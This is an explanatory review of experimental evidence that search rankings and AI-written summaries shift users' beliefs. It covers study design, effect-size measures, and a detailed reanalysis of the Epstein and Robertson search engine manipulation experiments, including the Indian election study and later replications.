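# Empirical evidence that search rankings and language model answers shift user beliefs

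## What counts as shifting a belief, and how is it measured?

Search engines and AI systems answer a question by selecting, ordering and wording a small part of the available material. Since 2015, researchers have run experiments to test whether those choices change what users think. They usually give different people different versions of the same search page, summary or writing tool, each slanted toward one side of a question, and then compare the people's opinions or decisions. Such material reaches many people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had more than 2.5 billion users a month. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults surveyed said they read AI summaries in search results.

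### One question, three systems

A parent has heard that raw (unpasteurised) milk protects children against allergies. She types "what should I know about raw milk?" into a search engine. The engine ranks pages and lists the top ones, each as a headline with a line or two of text. Some of the pages favour raw milk, some warn against it and some only describe it. The side a page favours is its *stance*. An ordering that puts pages of one stance above pages of the other has a *ranking bias*. Publishers wrote most of the words she reads, and she decides which links to open.

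An *AI summary*, which a language model writes to condense search results, reviews or other sources, adds further steps. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the most widely read example by sending Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Google first decides whether to show a summary. One appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the rest, so the parent's phrasing already matters. Google then chooses the sources. This choice does not simply follow the ranking, since 29.8% of the domains that the summaries cited were absent from the first page of results. Finally, a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the text. The researchers could not find support in the cited pages for 11% of the claims in these texts.

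A chatbot gives the user a single answer, often with no list of results beside it. The model may answer from its training or run a search first, and either way the user doesn't see what it left out. But she can ask follow-up questions, which a list of links doesn't allow. The distinction between AI search summaries and chatbots is also becoming less clear. Pichai reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google has combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, into one product.

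All three systems influence people through answer selection and framing. *Answer selection* is the choice of which facts, sources or arguments to show, leave out or place low. *Framing* is the wording and emphasis of what is shown. For example, "1 in 100 drinkers fell ill" and "99 in 100 drinkers stayed well" report the same fact but leave different impressions. Both kinds of influence can occur when every statement is accurate, so a shift toward a summary's stance does not by itself show whether a person learned something or was steered.

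### Four things that can move

After reading a summary that praises raw milk, the parent may change her factual beliefs, for instance by coming to believe that farm milk lowers the risk of asthma. Her attitude, meaning her overall judgement of raw milk as good or bad, may become more favourable. She may also state an intention to buy some, or change her behaviour by buying it.

In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured several outcomes separately. Participants rated drinking raw milk on three six-point scales, from bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise, and the researchers averaged these ratings into an attitude score. Participants also reported how likely they were to drink raw milk and how much they supported restricting its sale, each on a single item. All of these measures are questionnaire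 answers rather than observed purchases.

One can change without the other changing. The parent can come to think worse of raw milk and still oppose restrictions, because she believes adults should decide for themselves. She can learn that it may carry harmful bacteria and keep drinking it, because the risk looks small to her. People can also judge the same facts differently. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans the same small falls in unemployment and inflation, in a question that mentioned either a Democratic president or a Republican Congress. People rated the numbers less favourably when the question mentioned the party they opposed, by roughly 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. So answers to a question that sounds factual, such as whether unemployment "got better", can reflect party loyalty as well as knowledge.

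Prices, habits and the law affect whether people act on their intentions (some US states prohibit selling raw milk to consumers at all). The gap between intention and behaviour is even wider in elections. Voters see days or weeks of other news after the questionnaire, and their ballots are secret, so experimenters generally have to rely on stated preferences, which are much weaker evidence about votes than a count would be.

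### The standard experiment

The raw-milk study is fairly typical. Xu, Dash and colleagues recruited 2,004 US adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and assigned each person one of four disputed health topics. For each topic they wrote twelve mock search results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral, and shuffled the order. The *control group*, the people who don't get the slanted material and with whom researchers compare the others, saw only those results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries, following instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

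The model used only headlines and snippets already on the page, so people who saw a summary received no facts that the control group lacked, though they saw some of them twice. The design therefore tests the effect of adding a one-sided summary to a balanced page. It does not compare a one-sided summary with an even-handed one, and that comparison might give a different result.

A computer randomly assigned participants to see different versions. People who choose to read AI summaries may differ from people who skip them in age, trust or prior opinion, and any of those could explain a difference in views. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers on governance, explains that differences in their later answers then reflect the difference in treatment plus some random noise.

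The size of the measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. For example, if 50% of people favour raw milk after reading a balanced page, 55% after a favourable page and 45% after a hostile one, each slanted page has an effect of 5 percentage points compared with the balanced page. Comparing the two slanted pages with each other gives an effect of 10 points from the same data.

Researchers also *preregister* their studies by filing their hypotheses, and often their analysis plan, before they collect the data. A study with three outcomes, two positions and two stances allows many comparisons, and a few will appear to show an effect by chance. A dated plan lets readers check that the researchers did not pick out those comparisons after seeing the results. Xu, Dash and colleagues preregistered two main hypotheses, one on the presence of a summary and one on its position, each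 split across the three outcomes.

In an after-only design, researchers ask for opinions once, after participants have seen the page. This remains the default in political science, according to Liu and Zhang (2026) in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. The main alternative is to ask both before and after, which shows who changed sides. It also requires fewer participants, because researchers can use the first answers to adjust for wide differences in initial opinion. If the first and second answers correlate at *r*, this adjustment removes a share *r*² of the variation in the second answers. The required sample then shrinks to 1 − *r*² of its original size, or about half when *r* = 0.7.

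Researchers have long worried that asking people the same question before and after an experiment biases the second answer. The first question may prime people to think about certain points, commit them to their first answer, or reveal the purpose of the study. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) argued that researchers could largely set this worry aside. In a larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six established experiments on 13,163 US adults, both asking once and asking twice. Asking twice made the effects slightly smaller, but they still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision outweighs the small bias. Their experiments changed the wording or information in short survey questions, so the finding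 may not apply to a long search session. If it does, before-and-after studies of search should slightly underestimate how much beliefs shift.

Liu and Zhang discuss another variant, in which each participant goes through both conditions in turn. This design suits studies of survey wording better than studies of search, because someone who has just read a page of arguments for raw milk still has them in mind when reading the arguments against it.

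Many experimenters recruit people who are undecided or know little about the matter, because they can move in either direction and a single page does not have to outweigh years of reading. Xu, Dash and colleagues expected something similar, because older persuasion research had found that unfamiliar arguments were more likely to change minds. In an election, undecided people's votes are also the most obviously open to change. But the result then applies only to the kind of people recruited. For example, if a slanted page wins over 10% of undecided voters, and they make up 10% of the electorate, the page shifts 1% of all voters, assuming that every undecided voter sees it and nobody else changes their mind.

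### Points, percentages and d

Vote manipulation power (VMP), the main measure in the first experiments on biased rankings, is a relative increase. Suppose 40 of 100 people in a control group support a candidate, and 50 of 100 people who saw a slanted page do. The difference is 10 *percentage points*, or a relative increase of 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds larger. The same difference in points gives a larger relative increase when the starting number is smaller. A rise from 5 supporters to 15 is also 10 points, but it is a relative increase of 200%.

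Opinions on a scale call for another unit, the *standardised effect size*, or *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. On a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.3 between the groups gives a *d* of 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person then scores higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% for the average control participant. By psychology's usual conventions this is a small effect, and the two groups overlap almost entirely. Detecting small effects requires many participants. Xu, Dash and colleagues put about 400 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.20. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the same chance of detecting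 the same effect, an after-only study needs around 1,000 respondents in total, while one that asks twice needs 200 to 600.

One can roughly convert between *d* and percentage points by imagining a cut-off on the scale above which a person counts as a supporter. Under the bell-curve assumption, a *d* of 0.2 converts as follows.

| Supporters in control group | Supporters in treated group | Percentage points | Relative increase |
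|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 | 40% |
| 40% | 48% | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 58% | 8 | 16% |
| 80% | 85% | 5 | 6% |

Equally persuasive material shifts opinion by the most percentage points where opinion is evenly divided, and produces the largest relative increase where support is rare. A study of an evenly split, undecided sample will therefore tend to find a larger percentage-point shift than the same page would cause in a population that leans heavily one way, even if undecided people are no easier to persuade than others.

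### Guessing what the experimenter wants

If the top search results all praise raw milk and participants are then asked their opinion of it, they may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The resulting change in their answers is called a *demand effect*. Random assignment does not remove it, because only the slanted pages, not the control page, hint at an answer.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much participants change their answers to match what researchers expect. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers were looking for. The treatment effects stayed the same. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not reliably produce a demand effect.

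In *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Gaurav Sood, co-author of the study of party cues above, suggests that demand effects may be small because people who barely read the questions cannot act on a hint. If so, the same inattention would also weaken genuine persuasion. Demand effects could then be larger than the survey evidence implies in experiments that hold people's attention, as a search task with pages to open might.

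Researchers can test how much participants change their answers to please the experimenter by deliberately inducing that pressure. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposed signalling to some participants that the researcher expects a high answer and to others that the researcher expects a low one. The difference between the two groups' answers gives plausible limits on how far the wish to please could have moved the original result. A later overview, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. This is only partly reassuring for search experiments in which participants state a voting preference, see a plainly lopsided page and state their preference again. The purpose of such an experiment is easier to guess than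 most, so a direct check is worthwhile.

### Minutes and months

Half of the participants in the raw-milk study finished it, including the questionnaire, within 4 minutes and 34 seconds, so they reported their opinions at most a few minutes after seeing the page. An answer given so soon may express a revised judgement, or it may only reflect arguments that are still fresh in memory, and the two look identical on a six-point scale. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same people again days or weeks later without showing them the page. The control group has to answer again too, because opinions also drift for other reasons. Such follow-ups are expensive, and people drop out of them. If the people the page influenced most are also the most likely to drop out, the study will underestimate the lasting effect.

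Ordinary use also differs from the experiment because a person may see the same slant week after week. Repetition could add to the effect of the first exposure, and friends, news and rival sources could weaken it. A study with one page and one questionnaire cannot show which happens.

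## What did the first experiments on biased search rankings find?

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reported five experiments on whether the order of search results can change how people intend to vote. A *search engine manipulation effect* (SEME) is a shift in opinion or voting preference toward the side that biased rankings favour. Epstein and Robertson knew of no earlier test, but previous research suggested there could be an effect. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 91.5% were on the first page of results and 32.5% were on the top result. Researchers had also found that candidates tend to win more votes when their names come first on the ballot.

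Robert Epstein is a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology (AIBRT), a California nonprofit that supported the work. AIBRT's *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to the US Senate, reprints the paper in full and describes a shift of 20% or more as typical of such experiments. People often quote that number, but it is a relative increase, and the one experiment conducted during a live election produced a shift about half that size.

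### How the experiments worked

Epstein and Robertson built a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which looked and worked much like Google. It offered 30 real search results about the candidates, six to a page, each linked to a copy of a real web page. Three independent raters had scored how strongly each web page favoured one candidate. One group of participants got the pages most favourable to candidate A first, then neutral pages, then those most favourable to candidate B. A second group got the reverse order, and the control group got a list that favoured neither. Everyone could open all 30 pages, so the groups differed only in the order of the results.

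Participants first read a short biography of each candidate, rated both of them and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. They then spent up to 15 minutes searching, stopping whenever they felt they knew enough, and answered the same questions again. Neither the participants nor the assistants supervising the San Diego sessions knew the hypothesis or who was in which group.

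In four of the five experiments, Americans read about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. The researchers chose a foreign race so that participants would have no settled opinion. Average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 on a ten-point scale in the San Diego experiments and 1.9 in the national one. Participants were undecided because they had barely heard of the candidates, unlike an Australian voter still torn between the two after months of campaigning.

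The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area, who each received $25. The first used openly biased rankings. In the second and third, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one from near the bottom that favoured the rival. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, who were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid $1 each. They searched for about five minutes on average, compared with more than ten in San Diego. In both samples, people clicked most on the top results and spent the most time on those pages, so the order largely determined what they read.

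### What vote manipulation power measures

Epstein and Robertson summarised each experiment by its *vote manipulation power*:

VMP = (*x′* − *x*) ÷ *x*

Here *x* is the number of people in the slanted groups who, before searching, chose the candidate their rankings favoured, and *x′* is the number who did so after searching. The formula does not include the control group.

The national US experiment had 700 people in each group. Before searching, 317 people in the pro-Gillard group chose Gillard and 384 in the pro-Abbott group chose Abbott, so *x* was 701. Afterwards the numbers were 489 and 472, so *x′* was 961. VMP is therefore 260 ÷ 701, or 37.1%. But among all 1,400 people in the two groups, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%, which is 18.6 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

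In a two-person race that starts level, VMP is always about twice the change in percentage points, because the formula divides by the half of participants who had already chosen the favoured candidate. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig showed in *Watching the watchers* that VMP can exceed 100%. In her hypothetical example, support for the favoured candidate rises from 200 to 420 in each of three groups of 600 people, which gives a VMP of 110%. That is possible for a relative increase but not for a share of people. Epstein and Robertson nevertheless describe VMP at one point as the proportion of undecided voters whom rankings can sway. In the national experiment, the proportion swayed, net of people who moved the other way, was 18.6%.

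The same researchers partly addressed this in later work. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) obtained a VMP of 39.0% with a British election. They said it was also useful to calculate what share of the whole group moved toward the favoured candidate and what share moved away.

A before-and-after change could partly reflect the content of the 30 pages rather than their order, but the control group provides a check. After searching, 53.9% of the control group chose Gillard, compared with 69.9% of those whose rankings favoured her, a difference of 16.0 points. Abbott was chosen by 46.1% of the control group and 67.4% of those whose rankings favoured him, a difference of 21.3 points. The average is again 18.6 points, so the larger US result holds when only the answers given after searching are compared.

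The order of the results helped both candidates about equally once the control group's shift is taken into account. Zweig pointed out that Gillard gained about 25 points among people who saw rankings in her favour, while Abbott gained only about 13 from his, and suggested that Gillard may simply have been the better candidate. The control group offers some support for this, since it moved 6.3 points toward Gillard after reading an even-handed list. Subtracting that shift from Gillard's gain and adding it to Abbott's gives an effect of 18.3 points for her and 18.9 for him.

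The next table shows the results of all five experiments in the same units. The last column compares the slanted groups with the control group after the search, averaged over the two candidates.

| Experiment | Chose favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Change in points | Lead over control group, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 31 of 68 | 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 17.6 |
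| San Diego 2 | 30 of 68 | 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 22.1 |
| San Diego 3 | 30 of 68 | 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 10.3 |
| US national | 701 of 1,400 | 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| India | 728 of 2,150 | 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | no control group |

The San Diego effects are smaller in the last column because, by chance, fewer than half of the participants in the slanted groups initially preferred the candidate their rankings favoured, which left more room for that candidate's support to rise. In the third experiment, 19 of 34 people chose Abbott after seeing rankings in his favour, and so did 19 of 34 in the control group. With groups this small, one person changes the result by almost three percentage points. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the small local samples might have exaggerated the effect, which is why they ran the national study.

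That study is the best evidence in the paper that rankings can sway people who know almost nothing about a choice. Under the bell-curve method described earlier, its shift from 50% to 68.6% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.48, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. On a ten-point scale, people who saw pro-Abbott rankings also raised their overall impression of him by 1.35 points relative to the control group, and people who saw pro-Gillard rankings lowered it by 0.96. The sample was not representative of Americans, since half of the participants called themselves liberal and a fifth conservative. But reweighting it to match the population by age, sex, race and education only reduced the VMP to between 33.5% and 36.7%, depending on the method.

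### The experiment during the Indian election

Epstein and Robertson saw a weakness in using a foreign election that was already over. Voters in a current election know the candidates and hear about them every day, and either could weaken or cancel the effect of a ranking. So during India's 2014 national parliamentary election, they recruited 2,150 English-speaking voters from across the country who said they were undecided and had not yet voted. Each person saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

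| Candidate favoured by rankings | Participants | Chose him before | After | Change in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 709 | 115 | 144 | 4.1 | 25.2% |
| Kejriwal | 688 | 183 | 199 | 2.3 | 8.7% |
| Modi | 753 | 430 | 462 | 4.2 | 7.4% |
| All three groups | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 3.6 | 10.6% |

Gandhi and Modi gained almost the same share of their groups, but Gandhi's relative increase was more than three times Modi's because he started with far fewer supporters.

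The number of candidates also distorts the comparison with the United States. With three candidates, about a third of participants start out preferring the one the rankings favour, so VMP is about three times the change in percentage points, instead of twice as with two candidates. VMP was 3.5 times smaller in India than in the US national study (10.6% against 37.1%), but the change in percentage points was about five times smaller (3.6 against 18.6). The Indian result corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.1.

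The experiment in India had no neutral group. Zweig puts the share of voters that a ranking could shift at between 2% and 4%, depending on the candidate, but these figures could include drift of the kind seen in the American control group. Perhaps the 30 pages were more favourable to Modi than to Kejriwal, whatever their order. The average across candidates is more reliable, because a neutral group's support for the three would have added up to 100%. In the slanted groups, the favoured candidates' shares after the search were 20.3%, 28.9% and 61.4%, which add up to 110.6%. This total would have been 10.6 points higher than in any neutral group, or 3.5 points per candidate on average. The missing group weakens the main result only slightly, but it matters a good deal for the adjustment discussed below.

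The effect may have been so much smaller in India because participants already knew the candidates. Epstein and Robertson expected familiarity to protect voters, and the Indian participants' average familiarity was 7.9 out of ten for Gandhi, 7.7 for Kejriwal and 8.5 for Modi. The US national study also supports this explanation. Its VMP was 38.7% among people with low familiarity and 19.3% among the few who claimed to know the candidates well, a statistically significant difference. In India, however, the corresponding figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Modi, the best known of the three, also gained at least as much from favourable rankings as the other two did.

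So familiarity is probably a large part of the answer, but the two studies differed in many other ways. The Indian voters were in the middle of a campaign whose outcome would affect them. The researchers chose and ranked the pages themselves, and said they had a limited understanding of Indian politics. The participants may also have been less undecided than the description suggests, and some may have counted as undecided mainly because they hadn't voted yet. Zweig doubts that the whole sample can be treated as undecided, and 1,961 of the 2,150 participants switched neither to nor away from the candidate their rankings favoured.

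### Leaving out the people who moved the other way

Epstein and Robertson then recalculated VMP for India without the 56 participants who had chosen the favoured candidate before the search and abandoned him afterwards. This raised the figure from 10.6% to 19.8%. They call these participants' reaction an oppositional response, and they excluded them because, they suggest, a search engine able to customise its results would not send biased rankings to such people.

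Removing those 56 people reduces *x* from 728 to 672 but leaves *x′* at 805, because none of them chose the favoured candidate the second time. VMP becomes (805 − 672) ÷ 672, or 19.8%. The new figure therefore includes the 133 people who moved toward the favoured candidate but not the 56 who moved away from him.

This adjustment would produce an apparent effect even if rankings had no influence. Suppose 300 people search, and 100 of them already favour the promoted candidate. Ten of the 100 drop him and ten others take him up, all from ordinary indecision. He still has 100 supporters, so the true VMP is zero. Removing the ten who left lowers the starting number to 90 but leaves the final number at 100, which gives a VMP of 11%. The adjusted figure can never be negative, and it rises as more people waver.

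There was no neutral group to show how many people change their minds after reading about the candidates in a balanced order, so there is no way to tell whether the 56 were reacting against the ranking or had just read something they disliked. The adjustment also relies on people's second answers to identify this group, whereas a search company would have to predict who was in it before showing the results.

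The paper suggests that female conservatives, whose VMP was −11.8%, may react against favourable rankings. The published confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) implies that the number choosing the favoured candidate in this group fell from 17 to 15. A net loss of two people is too little evidence for a company to predict how this whole category of voters would react and leave them out of a campaign, and the paper's own test found no effect distinguishable from chance.

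The figure of 24.5% comes from the same adjustment in a smaller part of the sample. Midway through the study, the researchers hired an Indian consultant and, on 30 April, changed the rankings slightly on the consultant's advice. VMP was 9.5% among the 1,259 people who took part before the change and 12.3% among the 891 who took part after it. These percentages imply 42 and 35 additional supporters, or 3.3 and 3.9 percentage points. A difference of 0.6 points could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the old and new rankings, and the second group answered later in the campaign, when other things had changed too. Leaving out the 28 people in the later group who had abandoned the favoured candidate doubles 12.3% to 24.5%, which is still only 7.3 percentage points.

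The published margins of error are too narrow. The 95% confidence interval given for the Indian VMP, 8.3% to 12.8%, is what one gets by treating VMP as a simple proportion, as if 77 out of 728 people had answered yes to a question. But 77 is the difference between 133 arrivals and 56 departures, and both counts vary by chance. Allowing for both widens the interval to about 6.9% to 14.2%, or 2.3 to 4.8 percentage points. The effect is still clearly greater than zero.

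Epstein and Robertson write in their abstract that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", and they describe the Indian experiment as especially notable. As a relative increase, the claim holds for all four experiments with the Australian election, where VMP ranged from 36.7% to 63.3%. It holds for the Indian experiment only if one accepts the adjustment. They report the 10.6% openly and argue that a company with better data could reach 20% in a real election by tailoring its rankings. That may be true, but it is a forecast rather than a measurement.

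Many readers will also take "20%" to mean 20 voters in every hundred. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* called the claim that undecided voters could easily be shifted by that much implausible on its face. That doubt was justified for voters in a live campaign, where the measured change was fewer than four in a hundred. But a change of nearly 20 in a hundred did occur among people reading about unfamiliar candidates in a foreign election.

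### The most vulnerable groups

Among demographic groups in the US national sample, moderate Republicans had an even higher VMP of 80.0%, the highest the authors mention. (Zweig mistakenly attributes this figure to the Indian study.) In India the highest was 72.7%, among unemployed men from the state of Kerala.

Epstein and Robertson's main text doesn't give the sizes of these groups, but readers can work out the starting numbers from the confidence intervals. The 80% is a rise from 20 people to 36, and the 72.7% is a rise from 11 to 19. The highest result among many small groups nearly always overstates the true effect. Zweig compares the procedure to throwing a fair die until a long run of sixes turns up. Epstein and Robertson concede that the groups overlapped and were somewhat arbitrary. To show that moderate Republicans are unusually easy to sway, researchers would have to choose that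 group in advance and test a new sample.

Comparisons between larger groups deserve more attention. Republicans as a whole had a VMP of 54.4% and Democrats 37.7%, from starting numbers of about 114 and 310. That gap could be real, but it is one of many the researchers could have reported, and neither party was standing in the election used, which was Australian.

Later papers have quoted the extremes without these details. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* refers to shifts of "as much as 80% in some demographic groups". *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, the thirteenth study in a series that began with the 2015 paper, says the original study shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. This presents a relative increase as a share of voters and omits the 10.6%.

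### From undecided voters to election margins

To estimate what such effects could do in an election, Epstein and Robertson proposed a formula for a two-person race:

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

*W* is the largest winning margin, as a share of all votes, that biased rankings could overturn. The variable *i* is the share of voters with internet access, and *u* is the share of those voters who are undecided.

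In the paper's example, 80% of voters have internet access and 10% of those are undecided, so in an electorate of 1,000 the rankings might influence 80 people. If these 80 start evenly divided, a VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's votes from 40 to 50. In a two-person race those ten votes come from the rival, who falls to 30. The favoured candidate now leads by 20 votes among this group, which is 2% of the electorate and matches the formula: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02. That is enough to win for a candidate who would otherwise have lost by just under 2%.

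Zweig rejects the formula because VMP is not the proportion of voters whom a ranking sways. She is right about the wording, and right that a real manipulator would favour only one side. But the formula still gives the correct result when the undecided voters start evenly split. VMP is then double the share of them who switch, and each switch changes the lead by two votes, so VMP equals the change in the lead as a share of undecided voters. The formula is wrong when the split is uneven. If the favoured candidate starts with only 30% of the undecided voters, for instance, it overstates the change in the lead by two thirds.

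With the VMP from the live election, the same example gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.106, or 0.85%. That is less than half of the paper's 2%, but it would still exceed the 0.24% margin the paper gives for the 2010 Australian election.

India had three main candidates, and for three-person races the paper puts *W* at between 75% and 100% of its two-person value. The Indian counts give a lower figure of about 58%. Among people who saw pro-Modi rankings, his lead over Kejriwal grew by 7.2% of the group. Rankings that favoured Gandhi cut his deficit to Modi by 6.5%, and those that favoured Kejriwal cut his by 4.8%. These shifts average 6.2%, compared with the 10.6% that the two-person formula would use. If undecided voters whom the rankings can reach make up 8% of the electorate, the margin that rankings could shift falls to about 0.5%.

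Far larger claims circulated at the time. Business Standard's *Search engine manipulation can swing votes*, a May 2014 news report, said the Indian experiment had shifted around 12% of votes toward the favoured candidate, enough to decide elections won by up to 2.9%. If the researchers reached that margin with the same formula, about 24% of eligible voters must have been both online and undecided. The 2015 paper gives India 213 million internet users in 2013 and more than 800 million eligible voters, so at most about 27% of voters were online, and nine in ten of them would have had to be undecided. With 10% of online voters undecided and a VMP of 10.6%, even the two-person formula gives a margin of 0.28%.

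All of these estimates assume that every undecided voter with internet access sees the slanted rankings and reacts like the average participant. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objected early on that the effect might vary among undecided voters, and that not everyone uses search engines to research candidates. Participants in the experiments did so because the researchers paid or otherwise rewarded them for taking part, and the task was to search for information about the candidates. In the Indian sample, 71.7% said they had at some point used a search engine to learn about candidates, but that doesn't mean they would have done so before this particular vote. If only half of the undecided voters with internet access look the candidates up, the 0.85% in the two-person example becomes 0.42%.

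The formula also requires that these people vote, that the shift lasts until polling day, and that nothing else they read or hear counteracts it. Epstein and Robertson conceded that the effect might be temporary and speculated that it could instead grow with repeated exposure over weeks or months, but they tested neither possibility.

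## Has the ranking effect been repeated, and does order itself cause it?

Epstein and his colleagues have reproduced the ranking effect several times since 2015, but independent researchers have had more mixed results. The independent experiments suggest that a ranking changes opinions mainly by changing which pages people read, and that the order of the pages matters little once people have read both sides.

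### Repetitions by the original team

In 2017, Epstein and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, designed mainly to test whether alerts about biased rankings protect people from their influence. Without an alert, the VMP was the 39.0% mentioned earlier, close to the 37.1% in the US national study. Two of the four authors had not worked on the 2015 paper, but the first two, Epstein and Robertson, were also its first two authors.

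Epstein and Ji Li (2024) then tested issues instead of candidates in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* They recruited 1,137 US residents through Mechanical Turk and ran a separate experiment on each of three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They turned away anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic. The rest read about 100 words in favour of each side and then followed the same procedure as in 2015. The control group saw results that alternated between the two sides. All three experiments took place in March 2016, so they do not show whether the effect still occurs with today's users.

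The researchers used the VMP formula under a new name, manipulation power. The next table converts their counts to percentage points.

| Topic | People in slanted groups | Chose favoured view before | After | Relative increase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 (50.4%) | 155 (63.0%) | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 (47.6%) | 178 (62.2%) | 30.9% | 14.7 |
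| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 (53.6%) | 159 (63.1%) | 17.8% | 9.5 |

Epstein and Li suggest that rankings may have more power over some topics than others, because the increases in support for the favoured view ranged from 17.8% to 30.9%. Much of that difference may be chance, since support started at different levels but ended at 62% or 63% in all three experiments. When two groups of equal size see rankings slanted in opposite directions, about 50% of the combined participants should start on the favoured side, whatever people think of the topic. The fracking groups happened to start below 50% and the sexual orientation groups above it.

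The ratings on an 11-point scale support this reading. After the search, the slanted groups differed from the control group by an average of 0.9 to 1.2 points (a *d* of 0.3 to 0.4 for every topic), somewhat less than the *d* of 0.48 in the 2015 US national study. Participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at 7.3 out of ten for sexual orientation and 3.1 for artificial intelligence, yet the effect was no smaller for sexual orientation. This suggests that knowing the arguments does not protect people who have yet to form a strong view, although familiarity seemed to explain much of the weak result in India.

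### What counts as a replication

Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications of the effect, and Epstein is the first author of eight of them. Judging by their titles, several of the eight are about something other than the ranking of search results, such as YouTube videos, messages on Twitter, or whether people will disclose personal information when a website makes them click first.

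The other seven come from other groups. One of them, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), tested whether the order of a balanced set of search results changes attitudes, and found no effect in its main analysis. The citation is defensible if "partially" is taken broadly, because follow-up analyses found some signs of influence. But a reader who sees only the list would not guess that the list includes evidence against the effect.

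Researchers also use SEME to mean different things. Epstein and Robertson meant a shift caused by the order of results. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), a paper on how people check the news by searching, uses the term for a tendency to trust the majority viewpoint in the results. By that definition, an experiment that replaces half of the pages counts as a replication even if it never changes their order.

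Research on health provides the best independent support. In 2014, a year before the first SEME paper, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto published two experiments that manipulated Google's output on vaccination. Draws and colleagues say this work, and later work by Pogacar and colleagues on whether medical treatments are effective, showed that biased results change attitudes. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* reports similar earlier research in which people were less likely to answer a question correctly when results were slanted toward incorrect information, and more likely to when results were slanted toward correct information.

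Other groups have confirmed that a slanted results page can influence people. But Draws and colleagues noticed that one viewpoint had a majority on the first page in all the earlier demonstrations they reviewed. The same is true of Epstein and Li's experiments, where all six results on the first page favoured one side. People who never went past that page saw a one-sided set of sources as well as a slanted order, and either could have changed their minds.

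### Three ways a ranking could change a mind

Suppose the parent searching for raw milk gets five favourable pages followed by five warnings, and ends up more favourable to raw milk.

She may have trusted the favourable pages more because they came first. Epstein and Robertson (2016) attribute part of the effect to this trust, and argue that people acquire it through operant conditioning, or learning from reward. Epstein and Li add that about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the answer is almost always at the top. People therefore learn many times a day that the first result is the best, and may carry that habit to questions that have no single right answer.

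Another possibility is that whatever she reads first weighs more in her memory or affects how she interprets the rest. This would happen even if a friend had handed her the same articles in the same order.

Or she may have read only the top two or three pages, which all favoured raw milk, and so met more arguments on that side. Draws and colleagues call this an *exposure effect*. They use *order effect* for cases in which people give more weight to the higher-ranked pages among those they have read. That term covers both of the other explanations.

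The ranking is a cause under all three explanations, even if it works only by changing what people read. But the explanations make different predictions. If exposure alone accounts for the effect, a ranking doesn't influence someone who reads both sides evenly, and a one-sided set of pages is equally persuasive in any order.

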